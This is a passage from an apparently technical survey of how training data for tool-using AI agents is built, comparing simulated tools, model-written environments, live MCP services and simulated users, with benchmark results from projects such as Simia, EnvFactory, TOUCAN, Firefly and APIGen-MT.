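$$26.7 \times 0.04 \approx 1.07.$$

If errors are independent and every trajectory has the average length, the share with no invalid response at all is

$$0.96^{26.7} \approx 0.34.$$

Trajectories contain roughly one invalid response on average, and only about a third have none. The average holds however the errors are distributed, but the one-third figure assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A wrong total in the history can cause further errors, and some tasks involve many more reads after writes than others. If errors cluster for these reasons, more trajectories will have none. For example, if all of the roughly 1,070 invalid responses fell in 200 trajectories, the other 800 would be clean.

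Differences in length also raise the share of trajectories without errors. If half the trajectories had 10 calls and half had 43, about 42% would have no errors, even if errors were independent and occurred at the same 4% rate per call.

The usual mask keeps the student from learning to reproduce an invalid response, but the student still learns from what the teacher did next. Suppose the second `show_cart` had still listed the ribeye. The student would learn to repeat an action that had already succeeded if the teacher removed the ribeye again, or to ignore what a tool returned if the teacher declared the task finished. SimSAT's final judge may discard some of these trajectories.

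### Simia: whole trajectories from seeds

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, which generates fine-tuning data from existing trajectories, called seeds. A language model first discards seeds that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one seed, the tool specifications and the domain's rules, and writes a new trajectory in a single pass. It writes the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tool results, so this step uses no separate simulator. Afterwards, code repairs broken JSON and removes trajectories that call tools not in the specifications.

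Simulating tool responses with a language model quickly multiplies a small dataset. It expanded about 5,000 airline and retail seed trajectories into 90,000, and 76 single-application OfficeBench tasks into 30,000 trajectories aimed at several applications. Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8% on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench before training, 35.7% after training on the seed trajectories, and 49.3% after training on the larger simulated set.

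Li, Inan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data at equal size, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The simulated trajectories did about as well as the seeds on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection of tasks in operating systems and websites, and better on τ²-bench. This is some of the more direct evidence that simulated tool results can replace real ones. However, the gain on τ²-bench may partly reflect the teacher, because GPT-5 is newer than the seeds and the choice of teacher affects results. In another of their tests, the same student scored 40.2% on retail tasks after training on 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5, against 28.7% with the same number from o4-mini.

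Writing the whole trajectory in one pass avoids a separate model call for each tool response. But the same model chooses the agent's actions and writes the tool's responses, so it can plan them together, and the agent rarely has to handle an unexpected result. The final rule-based check also wouldn't detect contradictions between responses, such as a cancelled order that is still open three calls later. Simia also needs seeds and uses only the tools in them, so it adds variety within a domain but no new domains. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, student models trained on its OfficeBench-based data did poorly on AppWorld.

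A second version of Simia simulates the environment one step at a time for reinforcement learning, with o4-mini generating both the responses and the reward. On OfficeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher after this training (64.7% with two applications and 34.5% with three) than after training in the real environment (60.8% and 28.6%), although the difference is only a handful of tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages are more helpful. For example, when the agent tries to book a meeting at a bad time, the simulator returns a message saying that it overlaps with a lunch break, while the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message. The more detailed messages may speed up learning, but they also differ from those of the software the agent will eventually use.

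### SynthAgent: one stored response per call

Reinforcement learning makes repeatability more important. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and if Mara has headphones on order in one attempt and a kettle in the next, the rewards partly reflect luck. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, deal with this in their system, SynthAgent, by storing responses. For each task they keep a list

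$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M},$$

where $u_i$ is a tool name with its arguments, $y_i$ is the response, and $M$ is the number of stored pairs. When the agent makes a call, the simulator looks for an equivalent one in the list and returns the stored response. If there is none, it invents a response and adds it. All attempts at a task share the list, which averages about 30 entries after training and so fits in the simulator's prompt.

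The drawback of caching is that the response to a given call cannot change. If `list_orders` returns two open orders, it will return the same two even after the agent cancels one. In the food-delivery example, the second `show_cart` would still list the ribeye and the salmon. An agent that checks its work would conclude that the removal had failed, and training could discourage it from checking. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of the cache. In principle, a cache could index each response by both the call and all earlier writes, which would keep responses repeatable and still let the cart change.

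The cache did not prevent large gains on tests with a changing state. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 15.0% to 34.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 32.5% to 57.2% on its retail tasks. Some of this gain came from 4,000 mathematics and search problems in the training mix, since training on those alone raised the scores to 22.0% and 38.2%. Almost all of the rest disappeared when Lyu and colleagues stopped withholding details that the agent had to ask the user for. The gains from the simulated tasks therefore seem to have depended on learning to ask, and the quality of the tool responses may have mattered little.

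Lyu and colleagues also found that, with 5,000 tasks, a Qwen3 simulator with 235 billion parameters gave no better results than one with 30 billion. They conclude that simulating a tool is mostly formatting and matching. That is plausible for SynthAgent, because with its cache the simulator never has to work out the effects of a write.

### Breadth and fidelity

The argument for simulation is that it makes varied data easy and inexpensive to produce. To add an application, a developer needs a specification but no code or database of believable customers. In a SimSAT test with a fixed number of trajectories, student models did better when the data covered more domains. SimSAT spent about 54 cents generating and filtering each trajectory, so its 25,729 attempts would cost less than $14,000 at that rate. Simulation also avoids the outages and side effects of live services.

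The argument against simulating tool responses is that the student learns from a language model's predictions of how software behaves. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions against running code. It gave seven recent models the complete state before a call, the call itself and the tool's source code, and asked for the response and the resulting changes to the state. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time on average. Accuracy was much lower when a call did change the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state right for 22% of calls that made one or two changes, 8.5% of those that made three to six, and 4% of those that made more.

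For calls with one or two changes, the same model's written response to the agent was correct 80% of the time. So in most of these cases the agent would have received the right message while the underlying state was wrong, and it could not have noticed the error until a later call.

These figures are not directly comparable with SimSAT's 96.0% because the tests differ. Liu, Hui and colleagues required an exact match, even for values such as clock readings that may not be recoverable from the stored state, and ran the models without extended reasoning. SimSAT's simulator can invent any cart as long as later responses are consistent with it, which is easier than reproducing what a particular program would do. The low scores are therefore more relevant to simulating a specific existing system than to simulating one that only has to be believable.

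Other comparisons point to smaller but systematic differences. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that simulated tools written from documentation alone returned generic errors where the real servers had their own codes and formats. SimSAT has a similar limitation by design, since all 65 applications use the same error format. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025), models simulate screens instead of APIs. Human raters rated the results highly, but one simulator sometimes copied search results from a reference page and ignored the user's query.

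SimSAT's student models improved on AppWorld and OfficeBench, which run as real code, so these faults do not prevent useful learning. It is harder to tell how much they weaken training, because SimSAT's applications don't exist as software, so nobody can run the same tasks on real versions for comparison. Liu, Hui and colleagues propose training a specialized simulator, and their 4-billion-parameter model predicted states better than all seven larger models tested. But it works from the tool's source code, and a developer who has that code can usually run the tool itself.

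## Tools that run as code or as live services

To get a genuine response to `cancel_order`, the agent needs software that can cancel an order. Developers can have a language model write that software or connect the agent to existing services. With their own code, they can reset the database and inspect it after the agent has acted. They can rarely do either with someone else's service, but its responses come from a system in actual use.

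### EnvFactory: a model writes the software

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three model-driven agents to build each of its 85 environments, which have 842 tools in total and cover areas such as commerce, finance and travel.

1. A search agent looks for gaps in the existing collection, finds API documentation and usage examples online, and drafts tool specifications from them.
2. A code agent designs the database. For Mara's shop, it would define customers and orders and list the fields of each. It then writes a Python function for every tool and makes the tools available through MCP.
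3. A test agent writes small test programs. They check that the tools match their specifications, run without crashing, return the expected results and change the database correctly.
4. If a test fails, the test agent reports where the fault seems to be, and the code agent revises the code. This continues until every test passes or the limit on revisions runs out.

Generating an environment takes about 223,000 tokens, and 92.9% of attempts succeed. Models write both the code and the tests, so code based on a shared misunderstanding can pass. For example, if the agents writing the code and the tests both wrongly assume that customers may cancel shipped orders, no test will reveal the error.

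The code agent's prompt has rules that make the environment repeatable. Tools must not read the computer's clock, so the current time is a value in the database. Random choices should use a stored seed. Every environment can load a complete starting state and save it again. The prompt also forbids tools from returning fixed numbers or making up missing records, because a function that did so would be no better than a simulator.

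Next, the pipeline chooses tools for a task. It links tools whose outputs resemble other tools' inputs, and a model corrects the links. The pipeline also separates values a user would know, such as an email address, from internal ones, such as an order number. For example, before accepting `cancel_order`, the sampler searches backwards for a tool that supplies order numbers and adds `list_orders`. It then does the same for the customer number that `list_orders` requires. This prevents most chains that start without a required internal value, like the one in *ASTRA* that could start at `track_parcel` without a parcel number.

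A model then invents a user, fills the database to suit the scenario, and writes the user's messages. Another step makes the messages shorter and vaguer, as in SimSAT. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this step by comparing student models trained on 250 trajectories made with it to students trained on 250 made without it. The step raised BFCL multi-turn scores by 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 points for three sizes of student. These gains amount to between three and eight tasks out of 800, which is too few to show a clear benefit.

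An agent attempts each conversation several times, and the pipeline keeps the best attempt as a reference. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}},$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the student's calls match the reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final databases, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes unnecessary calls. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. An equal weighting of calls and state ($\alpha = 0.5$) worked best on BFCL. Comparing only states misses failures to look something up, because reading changes nothing, while comparing only calls penalizes other valid routes. The reference is itself a model's attempt, so the reward can also favor repeating its mistakes.

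### EnvScaler and Agent World Model

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took its themes from existing tasks instead of online documentation. A model read tasks from API-Bank and ToolACE, kept those that implied a changing database, and described the software behind them. Models then wrote each environment as a single Python class. The 191 finished environments average 18.6 tools each.

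To test an environment, one model makes 100 calls to its tools, some of them deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the code, the result and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Environments that pass at least 85% of these checks stay in the collection, so some of their tools may still have faults. Testing costs about 77 cents per environment, three times as much as writing the code. The total is about a dollar per environment, plus 6 cents for each scenario.

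EnvScaler also has a real verifier for every task. The pipeline fills the database first and then asks a model for a difficult task that fits the data. A model splits the task into $K$ conditions and writes a function $f_k$ for each, which reads the final state and returns 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The reward is the share of conditions met:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(S_{\text{final}}).$$

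Any route to the right state earns the full reward, and the functions don't need a reference attempt. But partial credit can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose Mara's task has two conditions: the headphones are cancelled and the lamp is still on order. An agent that cancels both items earns 0.5, and so does an agent that does nothing. The functions also can't check what the agent told the customer, so they can't grade the answer to a question like "When will my lamp arrive?"

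Song and colleagues used these functions as rewards in RL but apparently didn't use them to filter the SFT data. Xu, Wang and colleagues count 9,022 SFT trajectories and 2,550 RL tasks in EnvScaler. If the teacher attempted each SFT scenario once with a simulated user and once without, these figures account for all of the roughly 7,000 scenarios, so no trajectories were filtered out. The teacher averaged only 67 out of 100 on a sample of scenarios without a simulated user and 63 with one, so the student probably trained on many unfinished tasks. Qwen3-8B still improved from 28.9% to 37.0% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks after SFT, and to 41.9% after RL.

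*Agent World Model* (2026) starts from short, abstract scenario descriptions, without existing tasks or online documentation. Xu, Wang and colleagues compared their own models with the published models from *Agent World Model* and EnvScaler. One of the tests they used, MCP-Atlas, gives agents tasks on real MCP servers.

| Student and training data | Environments | BFCL multi-turn | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench |
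|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | – | 33.5% | 4.1% | 25.3% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 40.8% | 4.5% | 22.4% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 45.0% | 10.0% | 29.3% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 48.5% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | – | 41.3% | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 42.3% | 6.2% | 28.4% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 51.9% | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.7% |

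Xu, Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that their environments are more efficient, but at 8B, EnvScaler did better on two of the three tests. The comparison with Agent World Model is also uneven, because that project used only RL and the others used SFT first. When Xu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RL alone, it scored 41.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, barely above Agent World Model's 40.8%. Most of the apparent advantage on that test therefore came from the SFT stage.

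### TOUCAN: trajectories from real servers

For *TOUCAN* (2025), Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues used live MCP servers. They found about 2,800 on GitHub and Smithery, a public registry. They kept only servers that ran remotely and didn't require a key or a third-party account, which left 871. They then tested the tools and removed servers that returned errors or didn't work. The final collection has 495 servers and more than 2,000 tools.

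The rule about accounts makes it easier for others to rerun the pipeline, but it excludes some of the most widely used services. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues give Notion and GitHub as examples. The rule would also exclude Mara's shop, bank and email, because software that holds personal data usually requires a login. The 25 servers they featured most prominently offer tools such as weather forecasts, calculators, a dictionary and searches of medical papers.

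Five open models wrote the tasks. Depending on the strategy, a model was given one server, several servers or all 25 featured ones, and wrote a realistic request that required some of their tools, usually no more than three. Kimi K2 then rated each task from 1 to 5 on six criteria: the difficulty of choosing the tools, whether other tools would also work, the quality of the question, realism, how easily someone could verify the answer, and whether the tools would give the same results at another time or place. The last two matter especially with live services.

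Three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B) attempted the tasks. Fixed rules removed attempts that failed to connect, made no calls, received failed tool responses or contained local file paths. Removing failed responses makes the data cleaner, but it also removes examples that could teach a model to recover when a real service fails. GPT-OSS-120B then judged whether each remaining trajectory was complete and concise. Because it was also a teacher and a task writer, it graded some of its own work. No stage compared the final answer with a known correct one.

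So far, each trajectory contained one request, and all the available tools were relevant to it. Three extensions added variety:

- **No suitable tool:** The pipeline pairs requests with the wrong servers and keeps attempts in which the teacher makes no call.
- **Varied requests:** A model rewrites tasks for different kinds of user or adds constraints.
- **Several turns:** A model splits a task into successive questions or adds follow-ups.

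The full dataset has 1,527,259 trajectories, of which 567,262 have several turns. Not all are good; in a sample entry, the teacher used only one of the three intended tools and scored 2 out of 5 for completeness. The release includes the ratings, so users can filter the data.

For their own experiments, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues selected 119,300 highly rated trajectories, a third of which had no suitable tool. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-32B's overall BFCL score from 61.7% to 70.5%, slightly above GPT-4.5-Preview at 70.3%. The gains were smaller on τ-bench (38.8% to 42.3%) and τ²-bench (29.4% to 31.6%).

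A test with Qwen2.5-14B shows how much the extensions contributed. Training on the single-request trajectories alone raised the model's BFCL multi-turn score from 19.8% to 34.4%. But its score for making no call when no tool fits fell from 68.5% to 46.9%, and its score on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.0%. Adding requests without a suitable tool raised the no-call score to 77.9%. After all three extensions, the retail score was 48.5%. Real tool responses were therefore not enough, and the training data also needed the right mix of situations, as ToolACE also found.

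### Firefly: finding the answer before writing the task

TOUCAN generates its requests before making any tool calls, so nobody knows the right answer when the teacher starts. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses backward construction instead, exploring the tools first and then writing tasks about what was found.

The selection started with about 3,000 servers from Smithery, of which roughly 900 had any tools. A model then selected servers that had clear specifications and a useful function, needed no login, and kept no memory between calls. This left 240 servers with 993 tools in total.

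1. A model judges which tools could use another tool's output, which gives about 83,000 links. In an early trial without these links, nearly all the tasks needed only one step.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calls real tools and chooses each next step from a random selection of linked tools. The pipeline records every call and response.
3. The model selects some of these calls, writes a question that their responses answer, and stores the answer in named fields.
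4. A judge removes tasks that are vague, unrealistic or hard to verify, or that have more than one correct answer.

In one exploration, the model looked up the registration records of amazon.com and netflix.com. The resulting task is to find which domain was registered first and by how many years. The stored answer is that amazon.com was registered first, in 1994, three years before netflix.com in 1997.

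The pipeline turned 9,749 explorations into 9,275 candidate tasks, and 5,144 passed the judge. The accepted tasks need three calls on average. Generating the dataset cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task.

Lu and colleagues describe the labels as correct by construction, because real tools returned the data. But a model still selects the data and words the question. When human annotators checked 50 accepted tasks, tool outputs supported every field of the answer in only 80%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Among the candidates the judge rejected, 72% had fully supported answers, so the judge did little to remove wrong labels.

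Live data also change over time, and RL repeats calls too often for many public servers. Lu and colleagues therefore train on stored responses. If a call doesn't exactly match a stored one, a model can choose an equivalent response, write one based on similar calls, or return an error. In evaluations, 79% of the non-error responses were unchanged copies of real ones. But 35% of all calls returned an error, so the agent can be penalized for taking a valid route that the explorer never tried. SynthAgent's cache could return an outdated order list after a cancellation. Firefly avoids that problem because its tools keep no state between calls.

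RL on Firefly raised Qwen3-4B's score on 200 held-out tasks from 28.1% to 41.5%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 44.5%. Wrong labels and rejected calls may have lowered all these scores. The trained model also improved from 49.1% to 62.7% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, although Firefly contains no conversations with multiple user turns and no tasks that change state.

### What backward construction leaves out

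A task written from a successful exploration always has a solution, so the method doesn't naturally produce cases in which the agent should refuse, ask for a missing detail or report that no tool can help. For example, if Mara asks to cancel an order that has already shipped, the agent should change nothing. Developers can add such cases afterwards, for example by removing a tool, but they need another way to determine the right response.

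It also works poorly for questions whose answers depend on every available option. An explorer that has looked up only three flights can safely write a question comparing those three, but not one asking for the cheapest flight overall, because a flight it hasn't looked up might be cheaper.

The explorer's choices also limit how hard the tasks are. It makes a call because the tools fit together, whereas a person starts with a goal and may need to try several plans. Only 3.5% of Firefly's tasks count as hard. In a related criticism, Song and colleagues argue that pipelines that work backwards from planned tool sequences often produce poor tasks, and that one sequence is a bad standard when several would work. Firefly partly avoids the second problem by checking the final answer rather than the sequence.

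Firefly has no tasks that change data because of its servers, not because of the order of its steps. If the software can restore its starting state, a pipeline can try a change, undo it and then ask another agent to make the same change.

### Davinci-Tool: exploring, resetting and trying again

Yuan and colleagues produced 13,824 of the 30,395 trajectories in the *Davinci-Tool* corpus by exploring software first and then writing requests from the recorded changes. They adapted eight families of existing software so that a program could reset them. For example, if a customer named Mara had ordered headphones and a lamp from a shop, an explorer might cancel the headphones, and the pipeline would record that only order O-5534 had changed. A model would write Mara's request from that record. After a reset, an agent would carry out the request with some hints from the exploration. The pipeline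 would accept the attempt only if the relevant parts of the final state matched the recorded ones, so an attempt that also cancelled the lamp would fail.

The training data omit the hints, so the examples look like ordinary work. But the student may then be trained on examples in which the agent chooses a route for no visible reason.

The other trajectories use software that models wrote. The 191 audited domains are each similar to an EnvScaler environment, except that a trajectory must satisfy every condition to pass. If the starting state already contains the requested change, the pipeline generates a new target, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. These single-domain tasks supplied 8,026 trajectories.

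Another 8,545 come from 246 combinations of two to four domains that share records and rules. Such a combination could produce the task involving both Mara's shop and her calendar that *ASTRA* could not generate from separate servers.

SFT on the whole corpus greatly improved Qwen3-Coder-30B. Yuan and colleagues then restored selected states midway through a task, let the student try alternative actions, and used the verifier to check which succeeded. This produced 1,150 pairs of better and worse actions for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

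| Training of Qwen3-Coder-30B | τ²-bench, retail and telecom | BFCL multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.4% | 30.4% | 16.9% |
| TOUCAN | 77.7% | 41.9% | 22.5% |
| Davinci-Tool, SFT | 85.1% | 60.6% | 52.8% |
| Davinci-Tool, SFT and DPO | 88.2% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Yuan and colleagues used the same student and SFT settings for both datasets, so size doesn't explain Davinci-Tool's advantage. The advantage may still come partly from its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is newer than TOUCAN's three teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of verification.

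### Simulated, coded and live tools compared

| | Simulated by a model | Written as code | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 cents per application and 54 cents per trajectory in SimSAT | $1 per environment and 6 cents per scenario in EnvScaler, before the teacher's attempts | No software to write, but $9 per accepted task in Firefly |
| Fidelity | Plausible responses with some contradictions | Consistent behavior, but often invented business rules | Real data, formats and errors |
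| Breadth | Anything with a specification | Mostly software built around a database | Mostly public services without a login |
| Stability | Responses vary unless the pipeline stores them | The same state and call can give the same result every time | Data change and services fail |
| Checkability | Usually a judge | Code can inspect the final state | A judge, or comparison with a recorded answer |

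The costs cover different things, so they are only a rough guide. For RL, the cost of repeated attempts matters more than the initial cost. A simulator has to run a model for almost every call, while rerunning a Python function costs almost nothing. Live services may be free, but they limit the number of calls.

Breadth also depends on the kind of tool. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little for web search, where the useful content is the web itself. Live servers provide that content but rarely give access to private accounts. A simulator can imitate both web content and private accounts, although its search results would be invented. Existing software can also be hard to check unless it comes with its own tests, as many code repositories do.

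Song and colleagues also compare the three approaches, and give coded environments full marks for scalability, consistency, control, stability and transparency. They don't rate fidelity, the main reason to use live services, but they acknowledge elsewhere that model-written software may have unrealistic rules and that theirs doesn't imitate network delays or real error patterns.

It is unclear how much this matters for training, because none of these projects ran the same tasks with simulated, coded and live tools. In Davinci-Tool, students trained only on tasks from existing software scored 28.1% on MCP-Atlas, which uses real servers. Those trained only on the combinations of model-written domains scored 47.2%, with fewer trajectories from the same teacher. If only fidelity mattered, the first group should have scored higher. The combined domains required the agent to carry information from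 one system to another, and that practice may have helped more than realistic software.

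## Simulated users and multi-turn dialogue

Mara's first message named the item, said to leave her other order alone and included her email address, so the agent never had to ask her anything. Many customers would open with something like "I need to cancel an order." The agent then has to ask who is writing and which order she means, and if she picks one that has already shipped, it has to refuse. A student model that trains only on complete requests gets no practice with these conversations. SynthAgent's simulated tasks seem to have helped mainly by providing that practice.

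### What the user simulator receives

The prompt for a user simulator usually contains a persona, a goal, some facts to reveal when the agent asks, and a rule for ending the conversation. Mara's persona might be a hurried commuter. Her goal is to cancel the headphones and keep the other order, and she gives her email address only when the agent asks for it.

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu et al., 2025) uses a short prompt of this kind. The simulator must write one line at a time, reveal only what the current step needs, put the goal in its own words, and invent nothing. Once the agent has met the goal, the simulator writes a fixed stop marker and the program ends the conversation. The simulator has no information about the tools or the database, so the simulated Mara can't ask for `cancel_order` by name.

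The usual loss mask also covers the simulated customer's messages, so the student model learns to respond to customers who behave like the simulator without learning to write like it.

### APIGen-MT: the blueprint

APIGen-MT extends APIGen, an earlier Salesforce pipeline for single requests, to whole conversations. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that writing a conversation in one pass is error-prone because one invented detail can spoil everything after it. Their pipeline finalizes the task and its solution before generating the conversation. They applied it to the retail and airline domains in τ-bench, which have 15 functions that read data and 13 that change it.

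The first phase produces a blueprint with an instruction for the simulated user, the ground-truth actions (the calls that solve the task), and the outputs that the agent must report to the user. To get varied blueprints, the pipeline samples tools by a random walk over a graph of their dependencies. It adds some of the company's rules, some database records, a persona from a public collection and a few example tasks, and a model writes the blueprint from these. The sampling focuses on calls that change data, so the agent can later choose how to look things up.

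Each blueprint goes through three stages.

1. Code checks the format, runs the actions and records how the database changed. The company's rules, rewritten as Python tests, check that the actions were allowed.
2. A committee of language models reads the instruction, the actions and the recorded change. Each member gives a 0 or 1 for whether the actions carry out the instruction, whether the instruction is complete, whether the outputs answer the user's questions, and whether the task is interesting. The majority decides each mark.
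3. If the blueprint fails, a model summarizes the reasons and the generator revises it, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline.

With these revisions, 70% of the tasks passed. Without them, 28% did.

For Mara, the samplers might draw `cancel_order`, the rule about shipped goods, and her customer record with its two orders. The generator writes an instruction in which she wants to cancel the headphones, keep her other order, and know her refund amount. The ground-truth action is `cancel_order(order_id="O-5534")`, and the expected output is 85 euros. Code runs the call and records that O-5534 changed from open to cancelled and that nothing else changed. The rule test passes because the headphones had not shipped. But the committee flags the instruction for lacking her email address, without which no agent could find her account. The generator adds it, and the second version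 passes.

The pipeline builds longer tasks by combining approved ones. If another blueprint changes the delivery address of Mara's lamp, the pipeline can join the two lists of actions and have a model write one instruction for both. It then reruns the rule tests, because two tasks that are acceptable separately can conflict, for example if one returns an order and the other cancels it.

### APIGen-MT: the conversation

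In the second phase, the simulated Mara talks to GPT-4o, which plays the agent. She says she wants to cancel something. The agent asks for her email address, looks up her account and orders, and asks which one she means. She says the headphones, and the agent cancels them. When she asks about the refund, the agent tells her it is 85 euros, and she ends the conversation.

The pipeline compares the final database with the one the ground-truth actions produce, and checks the agent's replies for the expected output. It would reject an attempt that also cancelled the lamp or never mentioned the 85 euros. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task, and every distinct success goes into the dataset. The reported success rate of this phase was 67%.

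The trajectories average six user turns and seven tool calls, and the longest has 29 turns. Xu and colleagues found that tool calls averaged 4.3 when they compared the data with GEM's, so they may have used a different subset or counting method. Salesforce released 5,000 trajectories and a family of trained models called xLAM-2.

| Model | τ-bench | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.7% | – |
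| xLAM-2-32B, trained from it | 54.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.2% | – |
| xLAM-2-70B, trained from it | 56.2% | 75.1% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 46.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 47.6% |

The two largest students beat GPT-4o, which had played the agent in their training data. That is possible because the pipeline discarded GPT-4o's failures. τ-bench favors the students, however, since the blueprints used that benchmark's own tools, rules and databases. BFCL has different tools, so it is a fairer test. But the students also trained on APIGen's data and other agent trajectories, and Prabhakar and colleagues give no comparison that separates each dataset's contribution.

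### Sub-tasks and composed interactions

Users often decide what to ask next after seeing an answer, rather than starting with one fixed goal. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a simulator designed around this behavior and used for a 102-billion-parameter model. The simulator generates a broad task and splits it into sub-tasks, which the simulated user introduces over several turns. For example, a customer might first ask what they have on order, then which items haven't shipped, and only then cancel one. Later sub-tasks can depend on earlier tool results, so the agent has to keep track of those results.

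This simulator produced 177,375 samples with an average of 3.16 turns and 2.48 sub-tasks. Each contains about 17,000 tokens, twice as many as samples from a second simulator that generates single tasks. Upstage reports a score of 60 on τ²-bench after training on the simulated data alone, without RL. That data appears to include samples from both simulators, so we can't tell from the score how much the multi-turn conversations contributed.

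*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from situations that are rare in existing data. Of its 34,772 candidate trajectories, 41% had at most two agent decisions fit for training, and only 10% had such a decision after a real error. The paper therefore describes an interaction as a path of events, such as a failed lookup, a question to the customer, a second lookup, a confirmation and a cancellation. A model writes a request and a starting state for a path that has too few examples, and a teacher carries it out with working tools. In Mara's case, the first lookup could fail because she used a different email address for the shop, forcing the agent to ask for her name and postcode.

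The method also selects which of the teacher's decisions the student should imitate. For decision $t$ in trajectory $\tau$, the mask is

$$m_t = R_\tau \; \mathbf{1}[q_\tau \preceq A_\tau] \; e_t \, v_t.$$

$R_\tau$ is 1 if the task succeeded, and the bracket is 1 if the required steps $q_\tau$ occur in order among the actions $A_\tau$. The value $e_t$ is 1 if the call ran without an error, and $v_t$ is 1 if the agent had already seen the tool and any identifiers used in the call. The student trains only on decisions with $m_t = 1$, but the other decisions remain in its context.

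Suppose a private hint leads the teacher to cancel O-5534 without listing the orders first. The shop accepts the call and the final state is right, so a success filter keeps the call. But the order number isn't in the visible conversation, so $v_t = 0$. A student trained on that call would learn to guess order numbers.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-bench from 25.0% to 74.2%. Across five model sizes, the average score over τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL rose by 17 to 30 points. Hu and colleagues ran each task only once. The student models had also seen the τ-bench airline tasks in training, so the airline results don't measure performance on new tasks.

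### Simulated users compared with people

All these pipelines depend on the simulated customer behaving somewhat like a real one. Two studies tested whether it does by replacing the simulator in τ-bench with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these participants with 31 simulators talking to the same agent, GPT-5.2. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

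In both studies, the participants acted out written instructions. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) instead studied real customers, comparing 4,000 support conversations at the Brazilian bank Nubank with 1,000 simulated ones.

| Measure | Simulated users | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite turns | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
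| Turns with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Short turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) | 2.6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Conversations with at most 50 words from the customer | 22.4% | 89.0% | Alcobaça and colleagues |
| Conversations with at least 200 words from the customer | 14.9% | 0.1% | Alcobaça and colleagues |

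Simulated users tend to reveal too much information at once. A simulated customer may open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real customer would say only that she needs help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, simulated users often suggest another approach, while people are more likely to complain.

Zhou and colleagues turn each difference into a score. If a behavior has frequency $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

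$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o scores $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100 \approx 48$ on politeness. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customer's ratings match those with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic.

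This behavior makes the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators led to higher success rates than people did. Four models built specifically to imitate people or users led to lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

In the smaller study, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans, on tasks chosen so that its average with the simulator was 50%. These averages are close, but the gaps are larger when tasks are grouped by simulated success rate. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8%. Part of this second gap is an artifact, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted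 the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and the agent may have failed a task all five times by chance.

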